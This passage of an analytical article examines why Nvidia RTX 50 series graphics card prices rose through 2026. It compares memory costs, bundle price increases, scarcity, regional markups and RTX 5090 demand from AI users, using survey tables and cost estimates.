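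This calculation explains the shortage of the RTX 5070 Ti much less well, because that card brings in about as much per gigabyte as the RTX 5070 and the 8GB RTX 5060 Ti. Tom's Hardware points out that the RTX 5070 Ti needs a larger GPU and a more complex board than the RTX 5070. Another possible explanation is that Nvidia favored the RTX 5080, which has the same amount of memory and uses the same GPU design but has a launch price $250 higher. heise online's *Nvidia allegedly only achieved graphics card RRPs through subsidies* adds that the RTX 5070 Ti uses a partly disabled version of that GPU. Chip makers often sell such versions when manufacturing still produces many imperfect chips. After a year of production, Nvidia may have had fewer imperfect chips and more reason to sell the complete GPU in the more expensive card.

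Lin also said Gigabyte was still buying GPUs and memory from Nvidia as a bundle, and Mujtaba's sources said this arrangement had not changed for partners in general. That makes it more likely that Nvidia, rather than the board partners, was buying the memory from manufacturers at the start of 2026.

### Did memory costs cause the increase?

TechSpot argued in February that the cost of VRAM couldn't explain the rise in the RTX 5070 Ti's price. If it did, the prices of cards with the same amount of memory should have risen by similar amounts, but their average increases since November were not similar.

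| Card | VRAM | Average increase | Increase per GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 Ti 8GB | 8GB | about $40 | $5.00 |
| RTX 5060 Ti 16GB | 16GB | about $80 | $5.00 |
| RTX 5070 | 12GB | about $70 | $5.80 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 16GB | about $190 | $11.90 |
| AMD RX 9060 XT 16GB | 16GB | about $50 | $3.10 |
| AMD RX 9070 and RX 9070 XT | 16GB | about $40 | $2.50 |

The prices of AMD's three 16GB cards rose by about the same amount despite their different launch prices, as we would expect if AMD was mostly passing on higher memory costs. The RTX 5070 Ti's price rose by about four times as much. TechSpot noted that the price of a typical 32GB kit of ordinary PC memory had risen by about $120 over the same period, a smaller increase than for a graphics card with half as much memory.

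Differences in memory costs could distort the comparison with AMD. The GDDR7 on Nvidia's cards might have risen in price faster than the GDDR6 on AMD's, and Nvidia adds a larger margin to the memory it resells. TechSpot's cost estimates from November 2025 make it possible to check how much these differences could matter.

At that time, TechSpot estimated that 16GB of GDDR6 cost in the low $40s and 16GB of GDDR7 cost close to $50. It assumed a margin of 50% for AMD and 60% for Nvidia. At a 60% margin, costs are 40% of the selling price, so Nvidia would have to charge $2.50 more for every extra dollar of cost to keep that margin, while AMD would have to charge $2 more.

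A $40 to $50 increase in the price of AMD's cards would then mean memory had become about 50% more expensive. If GDDR7 rose by the same percentage, 16GB would cost Nvidia an extra $25, and the RTX 5070 Ti should cost about $62 more. Different margins therefore explain only a small part of the gap between AMD's $40 to $50 increase and the RTX 5070 Ti's $190. Even if GDDR7 had doubled in price, the card should have gone up by only $125. For it to go up by $190, GDDR7 would have to cost two and a half times as much as before.

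Nvidia was almost the only buyer of GDDR7, and the memory had no public market price, so its cost can't be checked directly. But the RTX 5070 Ti can be compared with the RTX 5060 Ti 16GB, another Nvidia card with the same amount and type of memory, which rose by only $80. If GDDR7 had become expensive enough to add about $190 to the 5070 Ti's price, the 5060 Ti should have gone up by about as much. This comparison supports TechSpot's argument better than the one with AMD, because it doesn't depend on assumptions about GDDR6 or AMD's margins. It suggests that higher memory costs accounted for at most about $80 of the 5070 Ti's increase, unless Nvidia or its partners were absorbing much of the cost on the cheaper card.

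Old stock is a harder problem. PC Gamer's *If this breakdown of the full cost of producing your favourite graphics* reported that in May the German hardware site Igor's Lab argued the RX 9070 XT looked cheap only because shops were still selling cards made before costs rose. AMD's February prices could therefore understate what memory cost by then. The same could be true of the RTX 5060 Ti 16GB, which TechSpot thought was still plentiful in Australia. But TechSpot couldn't rule out that shops and distributors had raised prices on cards they already had.

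Some evidence suggests that AMD had planned an increase of about this size. In December 2025, Tom's Hardware's *New rumor suggests 8GB Radeons could get $20 price hikes, 16GB $40* relayed a leak about AMD's prices, and the $40 figure closely matches the rise that TechSpot later measured for 16GB cards. The $20 figure fits the 8GB RX 9060 XT less well, because that card's US price had risen by $50 by mid-January, as much as the 16GB version's.

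Scarcity probably explains some of the rest of the RTX 5070 Ti's price increase. Retailers told TechSpot that the price kept rising as the cheaper versions sold out. Mujtaba also reported heavy buying around Black Friday, partly because customers feared that tariffs and the memory shortage would soon raise prices.

This explanation fits the RTX 5080 less well. Its price also rose 25% by February, or about $250, although TechSpot's sources said its supply was less restricted. Some buyers who couldn't find an RTX 5070 Ti may have bought an RTX 5080 instead, which would have pushed up its price.

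Nvidia may also have ended a programme that helped board partners sell cards at MSRP. On 23 January Roman Hartung, a hardware developer known on YouTube as der8auer, said two unnamed sources had told him about the programme, called OPP. According to heise online, Nvidia reportedly used it to compensate partners because the bundle of GPU and memory was otherwise too expensive for them to sell cards at MSRP without a loss. Hartung said Nvidia had ended the programme a few days earlier and that the RTX 5080 would be particularly affected, with a price increase of 40% or even 50%. Nvidia didn't reply to his questions.

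According to TechSpot's *Nvidia may have ended its Open Price Program that incentivized MSRP*, the discount covered only a limited number of cards of each model. Ending it could still have a large effect on TechSpot's survey, because the cheapest cards are the ones it would have helped. Without the discount, the lowest price would rise even if memory costs and Nvidia's production stayed the same.

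Nvidia also raised the price of its bundles. Club386's *Nvidia and AMD reportedly raise VRAM cost to graphics card makers* (2026) cites a Benchlife report that Nvidia told partners about the increase on 16 January and that buyers would notice it within a few weeks. Both changes came too late to explain the RTX 5070 Ti's first $100 increase, unless shops had heard about them in advance. They more plausibly explain the rise from $830 to $1,000.

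July prices followed a similar pattern. Across the ten countries, TechSpot (2026) found the RTX 5060 Ti 16GB 22% above its local MSRP, the RTX 5070 Ti roughly 20% above and the RTX 5080 18% above. Those increases are about $94, $150 and $180, although all three cards have 16GB of GDDR7. A $94 rise in memory costs would have added only 13% to the price of the RTX 5070 Ti and 9% to that of the RTX 5080. Some of the increase must therefore have come from something that adds more to the price of an expensive card, such as scarcity, higher margins or a lost discount. We can't determine how much each contributed from shop prices alone.

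### The 8GB RTX 5060 Ti became cheaper

Between February and July, the price of the 8GB RTX 5060 Ti fell by about 8% on average, while that of the 16GB version rose by just over 4%. In July the 8GB card sold for less than its MSRP in several countries, including the US. In Germany, the UK and the Netherlands, it cost exactly the same as in November.

| | 8GB version | 16GB version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
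| US launch price | $379 | $429 | $50 |
| US, November 2025 | $340 | $400 | $60 |
| US, July 2026 | $360 | $570 | $210 |

Memory costs can't be the only reason for the wider gap. If they were, the price of the 8GB card, which has half the VRAM, should have risen by about $85, half the 16GB card's $170 increase. It rose by only $20.

The rest of the difference probably comes from supply and demand. Retailers could get the 8GB card when they couldn't get the 16GB one, and Nvidia had a financial reason to keep making it. But many gamers didn't want it. TechSpot had called 8GB cards obsolete in January, and in July it took the unchanged prices in Europe as a sign of very low demand. Shops therefore couldn't easily charge more for the 8GB card, even though its memory was also becoming more expensive to replace.

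This made the 8GB version better value than before. At list price it costs 27% more than the RTX 5060, but by July the average difference was 16%, and in the US, Canada and Australia it was less than 12%. TechSpot found the card 17% faster than the RTX 5060 at 1080p, a common screen resolution. It still thought 8GB was too little for the price, but said the card made more sense than it ever had.

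Buyers who wanted 16GB had to pay much more or choose a different card. In the US, the RTX 5060 Ti 16GB cost only $30 less than the RTX 5070 in July, down from $120 less at launch prices. For that extra $30, buyers could get a faster GPU, but with 12GB of memory instead of 16GB. AMD's RX 9060 XT 16GB was the cheapest new card with 16GB, costing on average 22% less than the RTX 5060 Ti 16GB.

Buyers of the more expensive RTX 5070 Ti faced a similar problem. In November, they could have bought an RTX 5080 for $1,000, but by February that was the
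price of an RTX 5070 Ti.

### Prices in different countries

The July survey also shows large differences between countries. The table gives the change in each card's lowest local price since November.

| Country | RTX 5070 Ti | RTX 5060 Ti 16GB | RTX 5060 Ti 8GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | +32% | +43% | +6% |
| Canada | +26% | +33% | +11% |
| UK | +20% | +32% | 0% |
| Germany | +17% | +26% | 0% |
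| Netherlands | +24% | +27% | 0% |
| Poland | +19% | +20% | −3% |
| India | +34% | +33% | −1% |
| Philippines | +24% | +22% | +22% |
| Brazil | +16% | +20% | +3% |
| Australia | +8% | +5% | −17% |

TechSpot ranked the countries by how far their prices for all current cards except the RTX 5090 were above local MSRP. Canada had the largest markup, followed closely by the US and the UK. Markups were smaller in Germany, the Netherlands and Poland, and Australian prices were slightly below local MSRP on average.

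In April, the US was the most expensive of nine countries, with prices 22% above local MSRP, according to TechSpot (2026). TechSpot left Brazil out of the ranking because the country's import taxes were too hard to calculate.

Cheaper 8GB cards and AMD models brought Australia's average down, but the RTX 5070 Ti and RTX 5060 Ti 16GB both cost around 10% more than their estimated local MSRPs in July. Those estimates are about A$1,180 and A$676, using the same conversion as TechSpot's local MSRP of A$944 for the RX 9070 XT.

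Stock levels may explain some of Australia's advantage. In February TechSpot thought that prices were staying lower in countries whose shops had imported more cards before costs went up. Earlier imports could also be why the RTX 5070 Ti's price had risen only 17% in Australia by February, compared with 37% in the US, even though it was Australian retailers who had reported that they couldn't order more of the card.

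Local MSRP matters in these comparisons because Nvidia's official prices outside the US can be higher than the dollar price would suggest. Its official German price for the RTX 5070 Ti was €880, but TechSpot calculated a local MSRP of about €760 from the $750 US price plus German sales tax. In July, a German buyer could therefore get the card at the official price and still pay 16% more than the local MSRP.

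### Why prices stopped rising in spring

Graphics card prices rose by 2% on average from April to July, and were essentially flat if the RTX 5090 is excluded, but the RTX 5060 Ti 16GB rose by another $70 in the US. In May, PC Gamer found the RTX 5070 Ti at about $900, 20% above its US launch price. TechSpot recorded higher prices in both April and July, so the price may have dipped briefly between the two surveys.

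DRAMeXchange (2026), a service that tracks memory prices, expected graphics memory prices to rise again in the second quarter. By July, ordinary DDR5 memory cost more than four times as much as it had eight months earlier, while graphics cards were only 16% above local MSRP.

TechSpot attributed the stall in card prices to weak demand. Interest in the RTX 5070 Ti had collapsed once it reached $1,000, and retailers reported that overall graphics card sales were well below normal. They had bought much of their stock months earlier at lower prices. Nvidia and AMD normally respond to poor sales with rebates, which bring prices down, but that didn't happen this time, so most cards stayed at roughly the level they had reached by February.

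The timing of Nvidia's price increases fits this account. TweakTown (2026) reported that Nvidia raised its prices to board partners at the start of the year and again in May, but that the May increase applied only to the RTX 5090. Board partners therefore had no new increase in bundle prices to pass on to buyers of cheaper cards that spring.

By July, however, retailers were telling TechSpot that a 16GB GeForce card cost them 10% to 15% more than a few weeks earlier, and some board partners were warning that prices could eventually rise by as much as 40%. Retailers had not yet raised their own prices to match.

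## The price surge from July to December 2026

The gap between the wholesale and retail prices of 16GB cards closed within weeks. By August, the lowest in-stock prices TechSpot tracked had risen by an average of 15% across ten countries. They rose again in September and October, leaving the average card about 35% more expensive than in July.

The table shows the lowest US prices for five Nvidia cards. The July and August figures come from TechSpot's surveys, and the November price of the RTX 5060 comes from TechSpot's buying guide *The Best GPUs of 2026* (2026). The other two November prices are sale offers. *Get the cheapest RTX 5070 around this Black Friday* (Kampman, 2026) listed the RTX 5070 at $839, and two days later *This $1799 MSI RTX 5080 is the cheapest we've seen all week* (Kampman, 2026) listed the RTX 5080 at $1,799.

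| Card | MSRP | July | August | Latest price | Rise since July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 | $299 | $340 | $450 | $460 (29 November) | 35% |
| RTX 5060 Ti 16GB | $429 | $570 | $730 | $730 (August) | 28% |
| RTX 5070 | $549 | $600 | $800 | $839 (27 November) | 40% |
| RTX 5070 Ti | $749 | $960 | $1,050 | $1,050 (August) | 9% |
| RTX 5080 | $999 | $1,250 | $1,550 | $1,799 (29 November) | 44% |

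The RTX 5060 Ti 16GB and RTX 5070 Ti probably cost more by November than the table shows, because average prices rose 7% in September and another 10% in October.

### Nvidia's higher bundle prices

Nvidia had reportedly raised its bundle prices at the start of the year, and again in May for the RTX 5090 alone. The next increase affected cheaper cards too. On 28 July, TechSpot relayed reports from China that the increase added about 600 yuan ($89) to the cost of an 8GB card, 900 yuan ($133) to a 12GB card and 1,200 yuan ($177) to a 16GB card. AMD had reportedly told its partners that month to expect a 10% increase.

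All three Nvidia increases work out to 75 yuan, or about $11, per gigabyte of VRAM. They depend only on the amount of VRAM and not on the price of the GPU, as we would expect if Nvidia was passing on the cost of memory.

Board partners then raised their prices by more than the bundle increase. MSI added 2,000 yuan to the distributor price of two RTX 5080 models, 800 yuan (about $120) more than the reported bundle increase for a 16GB card. According to TechSpot, circuit boards, coolers and packaging had also become more expensive. MSI may also have been recovering costs it had absorbed earlier, or increasing its margin.

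### From China to American shops

Prices rose first in China, where some models went up by as much as 20% in a week. MSI raised the price of one version of the RTX 5070 Ti by 19.5%. A premium RTX 5080 from Colorful, a Chinese board partner, reached 13,199 yuan ($1,949), 59% above the basic Chinese MSRP. Much older cards also became more expensive. The RTX 3050 reportedly passed $350, and the GT 1030, a very basic card, approached $100.

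Some distributors and smaller shops took cards off sale because they expected to sell them for more later. TechSpot couldn't yet say whether prices would rise as much in other countries.

In Japan, the distributor CFD Sales gave its warning about Gigabyte cards on 4 August. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU prices spike in Japan* put Japanese prices at up to 41% above those on Amazon's US site, with the largest gap for the RTX 5060 Ti. The figure compares two countries, so Japanese prices had not necessarily risen by that much. Part of the gap may be tax, because American shops usually leave sales tax out of their listed prices.

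In the US, prices rose suddenly in August. On 3 August the cheapest RTX 5060 Ti 16GB still cost $569. By 10 August, Tom's Hardware had seen large increases at Newegg and signs of similar increases at other online shops. In TechSpot's August survey, the card cost $730.

A jump within about a week suggests that many shops raised the prices of cards they already had. If they had kept their old prices until that stock ran out, prices would probably have risen gradually and at different times for different models.

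### TechSpot's August survey

TechSpot (2026) found that GeForce prices rose by 19% on average in the roughly six weeks between its July and August surveys, compared with 11% for AMD's Radeon cards. The countries rank as follows by average price change across all eight RTX 50 models.

| Country | Average rise in RTX 50 prices, July–August |
|---|---|
| India | 34% |
| US | 24% |
| Poland | 23% |
| Australia | 22% |
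| Germany | 20% |
| Netherlands | 18% |
| Canada | 17% |
| UK | 16% |
| Brazil | 11% |
| Philippines | 10% |

India had the largest single increase, with the RTX 5050 up 53%. In the Philippines, the 8GB RTX 5060 Ti became slightly cheaper, though it had been unusually expensive there in July.

Australia had lost much of its price advantage by August, when the RTX 5060 Ti 16GB cost A$950 and the RTX 5070 Ti cost A$1,550. Those prices were about 41% and 31% above local MSRP, compared with around 10% in July. If large early imports had been keeping Australian prices down, shops were probably either running out of those cards or no longer selling them at the old prices.

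The US price of the 8GB RTX 5060 Ti also rose, from $360, which was below MSRP, to $500. The 8GB models were now among those with the largest percentage rises. Weak demand had kept the 8GB 5060 Ti cheap for months, so shops may have been slower to replace their old stock.

The version with 16GB of VRAM still cost much more than the 8GB version. The difference in the US was $230, up from $210 in July. TechSpot put it at roughly 50% of the 8GB card's price, and at 62% in some countries.

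Part of the August increase reversed a fall earlier in the year. The cheapest RTX 5080 in the US cost $1,400 in February, $1,250 in July and $1,550 in August, a rise of 24% from July but only 11% from February. Across all models and countries, August prices were 17% higher than in February. The price of the RTX 5060 Ti 16GB had not fallen earlier in the year. By August, it was 27% higher than in February and 53% above local MSRP, averaged across the ten countries.

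### September and October

Prices rose more slowly in September, by an average of 7%, according to TechSpot. In October they rose another 10%, or 11% with the RTX 5090 included, according to 3DMGame's *看不到一点降价希望* (2026), a Chinese summary of the survey that Hardware Unboxed and TechSpot published. Together with the earlier 15% rise, these increases compound to 35%.

That average is close to the increases of up to 40% that retailers were warned about in July, but increases varied widely by model and country. Excluding the RTX 5090, October prices averaged 44% above local MSRP. Canada had the largest markup, at 58.3%, followed by the US at 57.6%, Germany at 45.3% and Poland at 43.1%.

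Based on TechSpot's US price lists, thirteen Nvidia, AMD and Intel cards, again excluding the RTX 5090, cost an average of about 18% more than MSRP in July and 35% more in August. The markup had roughly tripled from July to October, though the October average may cover a slightly different set of cards.

The RTX 5080 had one of the largest increases. Its lowest US price rose from $1,550 to $1,580 in September, then jumped to $2,200 in October. *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* (Stockton, 2026) reported a slightly lower price on 29 October and noted that stock was limited. At either price, the card cost at least as much as the RTX 5090 had at launch.

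The October price increase varied widely between countries. RTX 5080 prices rose 39% in the US and 40% in Germany but 22% on average across the ten countries, so the other eight averaged about 18%. A higher bundle price should affect all ten countries to a similar degree, so local shortages would fit the pattern better. 3DMGame noted that some retailers were running short of the card.

TechSpot linked the increase to the limited supply of the RTX 5090, which had in effect made the RTX 5080 Nvidia's top gaming card. Gamers who wanted the fastest card they could realistically buy were now competing for the RTX 5080.

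The RTX 5050, the cheapest RTX 50 card, cost $310 in the US in September but started at $420 in October, 68% above MSRP. The card's average markup across the ten countries was 41%, and TechSpot treated the US price as an outlier. But the US price had reached $450 by the end of November, so the October increase wasn't just due to a brief shortage of cheap models.

### Why Newegg's median prices look different

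Tom's Hardware's figures for Newegg show the largest August increases on different cards than TechSpot's figures do. Tom's Hardware tracks median prices from June to August, while TechSpot tracks the lowest prices from July to August.

| Card | Newegg median, June to August | TechSpot lowest US price, July to August |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 | $370 to $470 (+27%) | $340 to $450 (+32%) |
| RTX 5060 Ti 8GB | $470 to $530 (+13%) | $360 to $500 (+39%) |
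| RTX 5060 Ti 16GB | $570 to $805 (+41%) | $570 to $730 (+28%) |
| RTX 5070 | $660 to $900 (+36%) | $600 to $800 (+33%) |
| RTX 5070 Ti | $1,100 to $1,100 (0%) | $960 to $1,050 (+9%) |
| RTX 5080 | $1,462 to $1,500 (+3%) | $1,250 to $1,550 (+24%) |

Tom's Hardware reported a 39% price increase for the RTX 5060 Ti 16GB, and other outlets repeated that figure, but the increase calculated from the site's own prices is 41%.

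The two measures give fairly similar results for the RTX 5060 and RTX 5070 but not for the RTX 5080. In early summer, the cheapest RTX 5080 was about $210 below the typical Newegg listing, but by August that gap had gone. The cheapest version had risen 24%, while the price of a mid-priced one at Newegg had hardly changed. The cheapest RTX 5070 Ti and 8GB RTX 5060 Ti cards also moved much closer to the median.

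Part of the increase in TechSpot's figures comes from the cheapest versions disappearing, which matters to buyers but isn't the same as a price rise across the whole range. For the RTX 5060 Ti 16GB and RTX 5070, however, the typical listing price rose at least as fast as the lowest one.

The RTX 5080's August median is $50 below TechSpot's lowest price. The RTX 5090 has the same mismatch, so small differences between the two columns don't mean much.

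Willetts (2026), in *Average Nvidia GeForce RTX 50 GPU prices rise by up to 39%*, found cards in stock at Newegg for less than these medians, but none at MSRP. He also saw a loose relationship between a card's VRAM and the size of its price increase.

### Did prices follow the amount of VRAM?

TechSpot found a closer relationship in dollar terms. In August, most of its US prices exceeded MSRP by an amount roughly in line with the card's VRAM. It compared these prices with its earlier estimate of what would happen if GDDR7 tripled in price.

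| Card | VRAM | Above MSRP in August | Per GB | Estimate if memory tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 Ti 8GB | 8GB | $121 | $15 | – |
| RTX 5060 | 8GB | $151 | $19 | – |
| RTX 5070 | 12GB | $251 | $21 | about $200 |
| RTX 5060 Ti 16GB | 16GB | $301 | $19 | at least $250 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 16GB | $301 | $19 | at least $250 |
| RTX 5080 | 16GB | $551 | $34 | at least $250 |

All the cards except the RTX 5080 fit the estimate well. TechSpot acknowledged this exception but concluded that higher memory costs were heavily affecting Nvidia's prices.

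Some evidence also suggests that GDDR7 had tripled in price. In November 2025, TechSpot estimated that 16GB cost close to $50. At the chip price VideoCardz reported in July 2026, the same amount cost $160, or 3.2 times as much. If Nvidia kept the 60% margin that TechSpot assumed, the extra $110 would add $275 to the price of a 16GB card. A 12GB card would cost about $206 more and an 8GB card about $138 more. These increases are close to the August figures, although the calculation depends on one report of chip prices and an assumed margin.

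Memory would account for $110 of that $275, and the other $165 would be the extra profit Nvidia needs to keep its margin at 60%. So even where prices rose exactly in line with VRAM, we can't conclude that the whole increase went to Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron.

The close match between the RTX 5070 Ti's markup and the rise in memory costs is also partly a coincidence. The card was already $251 above MSRP in February, when memory costs could account for at most about $80 of the increase. Its price then stayed roughly the same while memory became more expensive. By August, memory costs could account for the markup, even though it had begun mainly for other reasons, such as scarcity.

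Comparing July with August avoids this problem because it excludes changes from earlier in the year. The next table shows the reported bundle increase for each card alongside its average price rise across TechSpot's ten countries.

| Card | Bundle increase | As a share of July US price | Average price rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 | $89 | 26% | 23% |
| RTX 5060 Ti 8GB | $89 | 25% | 24% |
| RTX 5060 Ti 16GB | $177 | 31% | 22% |
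| RTX 5070 | $133 | 22% | 20% |
| RTX 5070 Ti | $177 | 18% | 17% |
| RTX 5080 | $177 | 14% | 15% |

Five of the six cards are within about three percentage points. TechSpot had noticed that most GeForce cards rose by around 20% whatever their VRAM. This is consistent with memory being the cause, because more expensive cards usually have more VRAM, so a fixed increase per gigabyte raises most prices by a similar percentage. The exception is the RTX 5060 Ti 16GB, a cheap card with a lot of memory, whose average price rose by less than the bundle increase would suggest.

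The US figures match less closely. The RTX 5080 rose by $300, far more than $177, and the RTX 5070 rose by $200, although its bundle rose by only $133. The RTX 5070 Ti rose by just $90. The averages are probably more reliable, since a single cheap listing can change the lowest price in one country. The bundle figures come from unconfirmed reports in China, and Nvidia may have charged partners differently elsewhere.

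By late November, the link between price increases and VRAM had become much weaker. The RTX 5060 was about $20 per gigabyte above its MSRP and the RTX 5070 about $24, little more than in August, but the RTX 5080 was $50 per gigabyte above its MSRP even at the best sale price. The RTX 5080's price rose by $249 after August. It would have risen by about $52 if memory had added the same amount per gigabyte as it did to the RTX 5070's price. Most of the increase must have come from something specific to the RTX 5080, most likely the shortage of high-end cards.

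### Black Friday and the end of November

Black Friday brought few bargains. The best offer Kampman had seen on an RTX 5070 during the sales was $839 for a Gigabyte model. That was 53% above MSRP and $39 more than the cheapest RTX 5070 in August, when no sale was on.

MSI's $1,799 RTX 5080 was 18% cheaper than October's lowest price. But every other RTX 5080 Kampman could find cost hundreds of dollars more, so most buyers would still have had to pay around $2,000 or more once the MSI card sold out.

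Among the cheaper cards, the RTX 5060 cost $460 on 29 November, only $10 more than in August, and the RTX 5050 cost $450. The two had launched $50 apart, and the $10 difference now left little reason to choose the slower RTX 5050.

TechSpot's guide, published that day, advised readers not to buy a graphics card if they could avoid it. Its "mainstream" category ran from $700 to $850, a range that would have included the RTX 5070 Ti at launch. It also said that availability was increasingly limited and that cards often cost two or three times their intended price. The RTX 5090 did cost that much and the RTX 5080 nearly did, but the RTX 5060 and RTX 5070 cost about one and a half times their MSRPs.

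Buyers who waited also had to consider a rumour of much larger increases. In November, TechRadar's *Nvidia GPU price hike rumor* relayed an unconfirmed claim that the RTX 5080 could rise to $3,000, about three times its launch price, and the RTX 5070 Ti to $2,000, about 2.7 times its launch price.

Memory costs alone would be unlikely to raise prices that far. In July, TechSpot cited analysts who warned that RAM prices could rise by 40% to 50% in the third quarter and another 30% to 40% in the fourth, for a total increase of 82% to 110% by the end of the year. If GDDR7 followed the same path from its reported July price, 16GB would cost Nvidia about $130 to $175 more. At a 60% margin, that would add roughly $330 to $440 to the price of a card. The RTX 5070 Ti would have to rise by $950 from its August price to reach $2,000, so the rumour could only come true if memory prices rose much faster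 than those analysts expected or the cards became much scarcer.

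## The RTX 5090

The shortage that pushed up RTX 5080 prices in October began with the RTX 5090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card. The 5090 has 32GB of VRAM, twice as much as any other desktop card in the RTX 50 series, and launched at $1,999. By late October 2026, the cheapest one in stock in the US cost $9,400, though Newegg was selling the 5090 for much less by mid-November.

### How the price rose

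The RTX 5090 has never sold for less than its launch price, according to Tom's Hardware. Even in November 2025, when many other cards were close to MSRP, it cost at least $2,500. The table gives the lowest in-stock US prices from TechSpot. The September and October figures come from 3DM's *Hardware Unboxed：显卡低价库存三个月平均涨约35%* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same survey.

| Month | Lowest US price | Above MSRP |
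|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $2,500 | 25% |
| February 2026 | $3,500 | 75% |
| July 2026 | $3,980 | 99% |
| August 2026 | $4,900 | 145% |
| September 2026 | $6,890 | 245% |
| October 2026 | $9,400 | 370% |

The RTX 5090's price, like the RTX 5070 Ti's, began to climb before The Information reported the pause. TechRadar's *High-end PC gaming is in big trouble, thanks to AI* (2026) reported that some retailers were already charging almost double the launch price at the start of 2026. By February, the lowest price had risen by an average of 31% across TechSpot's ten countries, and by about 50% in India and Poland, TechRadar (2026) reported.

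Prices for most cards then stopped rising until July, but the RTX 5090's price rose by another 18% on average. Nvidia's May price increase for board partners, which reportedly applied to this card alone, probably contributed.

On 31 December 2025, Beschizza joked in *Get ready for the $5090 5090* (2025) that the RTX 5090's price would rise to match its model number. On 1 September 2026, a standard model cost $5,090, according to TechSpot's *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090* (2026).

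The RTX 5090's price increases were unusually similar from country to country. Between July and August, it rose by between 16% and 24% in all ten countries, while the RTX 5060 rose by between 10% and 43%. In October, the RTX 5090 rose 36% in the US and 42% in Germany, where it reached €8,000, and an average of about 30% in the other eight countries. A worldwide shortage, or buyers in many countries competing for the same cards, would explain such even increases better than local stock levels.

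### Shop prices and marketplace prices

Online retailers such as Amazon and Newegg sell some goods themselves and also let independent sellers list products on their sites. These sellers set their own prices, so an RTX 5090 listed on Amazon may cost far more than Amazon itself would charge. A listing also shows only the asking price, and the card may not have sold at that price.

Buyers could still get the card from ordinary shops until September. In *Nvidia's fastest graphics cards get US price increase at Best Buy, Amazon*, Khullar (2026) reported prices above $4,300 at the end of July. Tom's Hardware recorded a lowest price of $5,199 at the beginning of September.

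By 14 September, retailers had almost no stock of their own left. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US* found only marketplace sellers at Newegg and Amazon, most of them asking between $6,500 and $9,500. The cheapest offers carried obvious risks. Newegg's was $6,449, from a fairly new seller rated 2.8 out of 5, and Amazon's was $6,395, from a seller with several recent complaints about orders that never arrived. Another version of the same MSI card was listed at $8,699, which suggests how arbitrary prices had become.

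TechSpot's September price of $6,890 is within the range that marketplace sellers were asking, so its autumn figures may include some marketplace listings. Part of the increase from $4,900 in August could therefore come from a change in who was selling the card.

In October, shop prices caught up with marketplace prices. On 10 October, Best Buy had four models in stock, priced from $8,044.99 to more than $9,000, according to *NVIDIA May Scrap RTX 5090 Production To Feed Surging AI Demand* (Lilly, 2026). The $8,500 Amazon price in headlines a week later was probably a marketplace listing, but by then it was no longer much higher than prices at large shops.

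Stock returned in November. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* reported on 15 November that prices started at $6,599 and that Newegg itself was selling 11 of the 21 models. The starting price was 30% below October's lowest price and slightly below September's, but still 3.3 times MSRP.

Prices at the end of the month are less certain. On 26 November, *The cheapest RTX 5090 PC this Black Friday is somehow $8,299* (Athow, 2026) described a complete Maingear gaming PC as costing barely more than the card alone. The PC cost $1,700 more than the $6,599 card, so either the cheapest cards had sold out again or Athow was comparing the PC with a more expensive version.

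### Why AI users want it

TechSpot attributes the RTX 5090's price largely to its AI performance and its 32GB of memory. Many AI models can run on a single PC, but they work best when they fit entirely in the graphics card's memory (VRAM). A model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up 30GB if each parameter uses one byte. That would fit on an RTX 5090 with little room to spare, but it is nearly twice the memory of a 16GB card. Users can compress a model, but this usually reduces its quality.

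Small companies, researchers and hobbyists could originally buy the RTX 5090, a very fast GPU with 32GB of memory, for $1,999. Cards with more memory are mostly professional products that cost much more. Even at $3,500 in February, the RTX 5090 cost far less than Nvidia's best professional cards.

That advantage shrank as the RTX 5090's price rose. The 96GB RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell reached $13,250 during 2026, according to a Wccftech (2026) headline. Three RTX 5090s have the same total memory and would have cost $10,500 at February's price and $28,200 at October's. The two options cost the same when an RTX 5090 is about $4,400, a price it passed in August. Above that price, the professional card provides more memory for the money, if its own price hasn't risen further.

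Some AI users would still have reasons to buy the gaming card. Three RTX 5090s can do more calculations than one RTX Pro 6000, and a buyer whose model fits in 32GB doesn't need 96GB. But these figures make it harder to explain a $9,400 price by AI demand alone. Scarcity, and sellers' expectation that it would worsen, probably mattered more in October than in February.

### Why Nvidia earns more from the same chip in professional cards

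The RTX 5090 uses Nvidia's GB202 GPU. Nvidia also puts this chip in professional cards for AI, design and other workstation tasks, including the RTX Pro 6000 and the 48GB RTX Pro 5000. Every GB202 that goes into one of these cards is unavailable for an RTX 5090.

The July chip prices reported by VideoCardz, $20 for 2GB and $60 to $70 for 3GB, allow a rough comparison.

| | RTX 5090 | RTX Pro 6000 |
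|---|---|---|
| Memory | 16 × 2GB | 32 × 3GB |
| Memory cost | $320 | $1,920–2,240 |
| Card price | $1,999 (MSRP) | $13,250 |
| Left after memory | $1,679 | $11,010–11,330 |
| Left per GB | $52 | $115–118 |

The RTX Pro 6000 leaves more than six times as much money per GPU as the RTX 5090 and more than twice as much per gigabyte of memory, so Nvidia has a reason to favour it whether GPUs or memory are in shorter supply. The gap was narrower before the professional card's price rose by more than 50%, but still large.

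Tom's Hardware's *GPU price tracking 2026* (2026) relays a claim that Nvidia allocates memory by how much money it can make per gigabyte. If that is true, the RTX 5090 would be protected among gaming cards, because its launch price works out to $62 per gigabyte, level with the RTX 5080 and well above the rest of the range. It would lose out only to professional cards.

These are retail prices, so Nvidia receives only part of the money. An RTX 5090 sold for $9,400 would leave about $9,080 after the cost of memory, not far below the professional card. But Nvidia sets its bundle price beforehand, so if a seller then doubles the price of the finished card, the seller keeps most of the extra money. High retail prices therefore don't necessarily give Nvidia much more reason to make RTX 5090s, unless it raises its own prices to match.

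Nvidia also has reason to keep making some RTX 5090s. Like the RTX 5070 Ti, the card uses a partly disabled version of its GPU, so Nvidia can use it for chips that aren't good enough for the RTX Pro 6000. However, some of those chips could go into the RTX Pro 5000 instead.

### Did Nvidia stop making the card?

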